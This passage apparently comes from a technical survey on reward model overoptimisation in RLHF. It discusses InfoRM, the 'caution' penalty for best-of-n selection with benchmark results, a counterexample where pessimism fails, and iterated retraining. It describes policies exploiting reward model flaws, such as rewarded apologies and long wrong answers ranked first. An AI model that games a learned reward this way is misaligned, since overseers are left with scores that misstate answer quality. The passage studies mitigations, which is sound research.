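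These assumptions fit InfoRM only loosely. It computes the reward from the code with a neural network, and it learns the code from the same comparisons, so the code isn't fixed in advance. The derivation also takes the worst case separately for each answer, and treats this as equal to the worst case for the whole policy. If a policy gives two answers with opposite codes equally often, errors in the weights cancel in its average reward, but the penalty still applies to both answers. A pessimistic penalty should also shrink as people make more comparisons, whereas this one stays the same unless the designer lowers its weight. The result explains why the penalty may work, but does not give InfoRM the guarantees of pessimistic methods.

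A designer can also use the same distance to decide when to stop training. Miao and colleagues measured the share of answers whose distance would have a probability below 1 per cent for the starting model, and found that it rose sharply when overoptimisation began. Computing this share requires no new human labels, but it measures how unusual the answers are, so unusually good answers may raise it too.

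### Caution in choosing among answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply a similar penalty to best-of-n selection, where the language model itself stays fixed. They take the signals from one of the reward model's inner layers and train a smaller network to predict them on ordinary answers. The prediction error should be large for unusual answers. The method, which they call caution, selects the answer with the highest value of

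fitted reward − λ × squared prediction error

They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of reasoning problems with known answers. The smaller network had seen only ordinary answers to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell of the table gives the highest accuracy for any n, followed by the accuracy with 512 answers:

| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
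|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy with 512 answers by almost 10 points. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary answer worked best. This resembles the survival instinct in offline reinforcement learning, where staying within the data can produce good results even with a wrong reward. Ordinary answers may also do better because they follow the required format. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the format first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

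Accuracy depended heavily on which signals the smaller network predicted. With 512 answers and λ = 0.8, it was 81.0 per cent when the network predicted the reward model's own signals and 74.9 per cent when it predicted a random network, as in random network distillation. The designs with the lowest prediction error gave slightly worse selections, probably because they also predicted unusual answers well.

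Yu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case with a linear reward, caution's advantage over ordinary best-of-n selection grows at least as fast as √(log n). The proof requires strong conditions on both networks.

### When pessimism cannot choose

Pessimism can also fail completely when the task is easy. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a learner that must pick a good answer from a list. Each answer has a reward of 1 (good) or 0, and the list very probably contains at least one good answer. The learner knows a set of possible reward functions and has labelled lists for earlier prompts. Pessimism gives each new answer the lowest reward it has under any function in the set that fits those labels.

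In their counterexample, every prompt has two possible answers, A and B. For all prompts except one, A is good and B may be good or bad. For the exceptional prompt, B is good and A may be good or bad. The learner doesn't know which prompt is the exception.

Suppose a new prompt arrives with both answers, A and B, on the list. Under one reward function that fits the past labels, only A is good. Under another that also fits them, this prompt is the exception and only B is good. The lowest reward is therefore 0 for both answers, so pessimism gives no reason to prefer either.

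Yet always choosing A is wrong for at most one prompt. That prompt will probably appear in the training data unless it is rare, in which case the mistake hardly matters. The example is consistent with pessimism's guarantee, which limits the loss to the amount by which the agent underestimates the best action's reward. Here that amount is 1, the full range of the reward, so the guarantee allows any possible loss.

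Hanneke and colleagues solve the problem with a tournament. The learner first learns to tell the good answer from the bad one in a pair. It then compares every pair of answers on the new list and picks the answer with the most wins. If a list has two good and three bad answers and the learner judges every mixed pair correctly, each good answer has at least three wins and each bad one at most two. In the counterexample, the learner can learn that A normally beats B, but it can't be certain that this holds for any given new prompt.

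Pessimism succeeds in another of their examples, where the answers have a fixed order and all answers up to some unknown point are good. The first answer must then be good if any is, so pessimism picks it. Whether pessimism succeeds therefore depends on the set of possible rewards as well as the amount of data.

### Retraining on new labels

Asking people about the new policy's answers is the reward-model equivalent of trying an overrated action. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether this corrects the reward model. In each of four rounds, they had the current policy write pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and a 7-billion-parameter reward model label them, again in place of people. They then fitted a new 70-million-parameter reward model and trained the policy on it. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

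In the first round, the true score collapsed and became negative once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences if each round's policy training restarted from the original model. The gap between fitted and true scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained with every design.

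Fitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds together worked best, but by the fourth round this also meant using four times as many comparisons as in the first. Reward models fitted only to the latest round's comparisons, and so to no more data than in the first round, also prevented the collapse. It therefore probably matters which policy the compared answers come from, as it did for the passive agents that improved once they could collect some of their own data.

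New labels corrected the reward model more easily than they corrected a policy that had already overoptimised. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest policy instead of restarting, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. They attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which leaves later training few alternatives to learn from. Starting each round from a blend of earlier policies gave steady improvement on average, but could not fix the runs with the worst overoptimisation.

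*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead adapts the reward model during policy training, using the policy's internal signals. In one example, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. The policy's internal signals differed between overoptimised and normal answers, so they can help detect overoptimisation. But they cannot show what people would think of an answer that nobody has judged.
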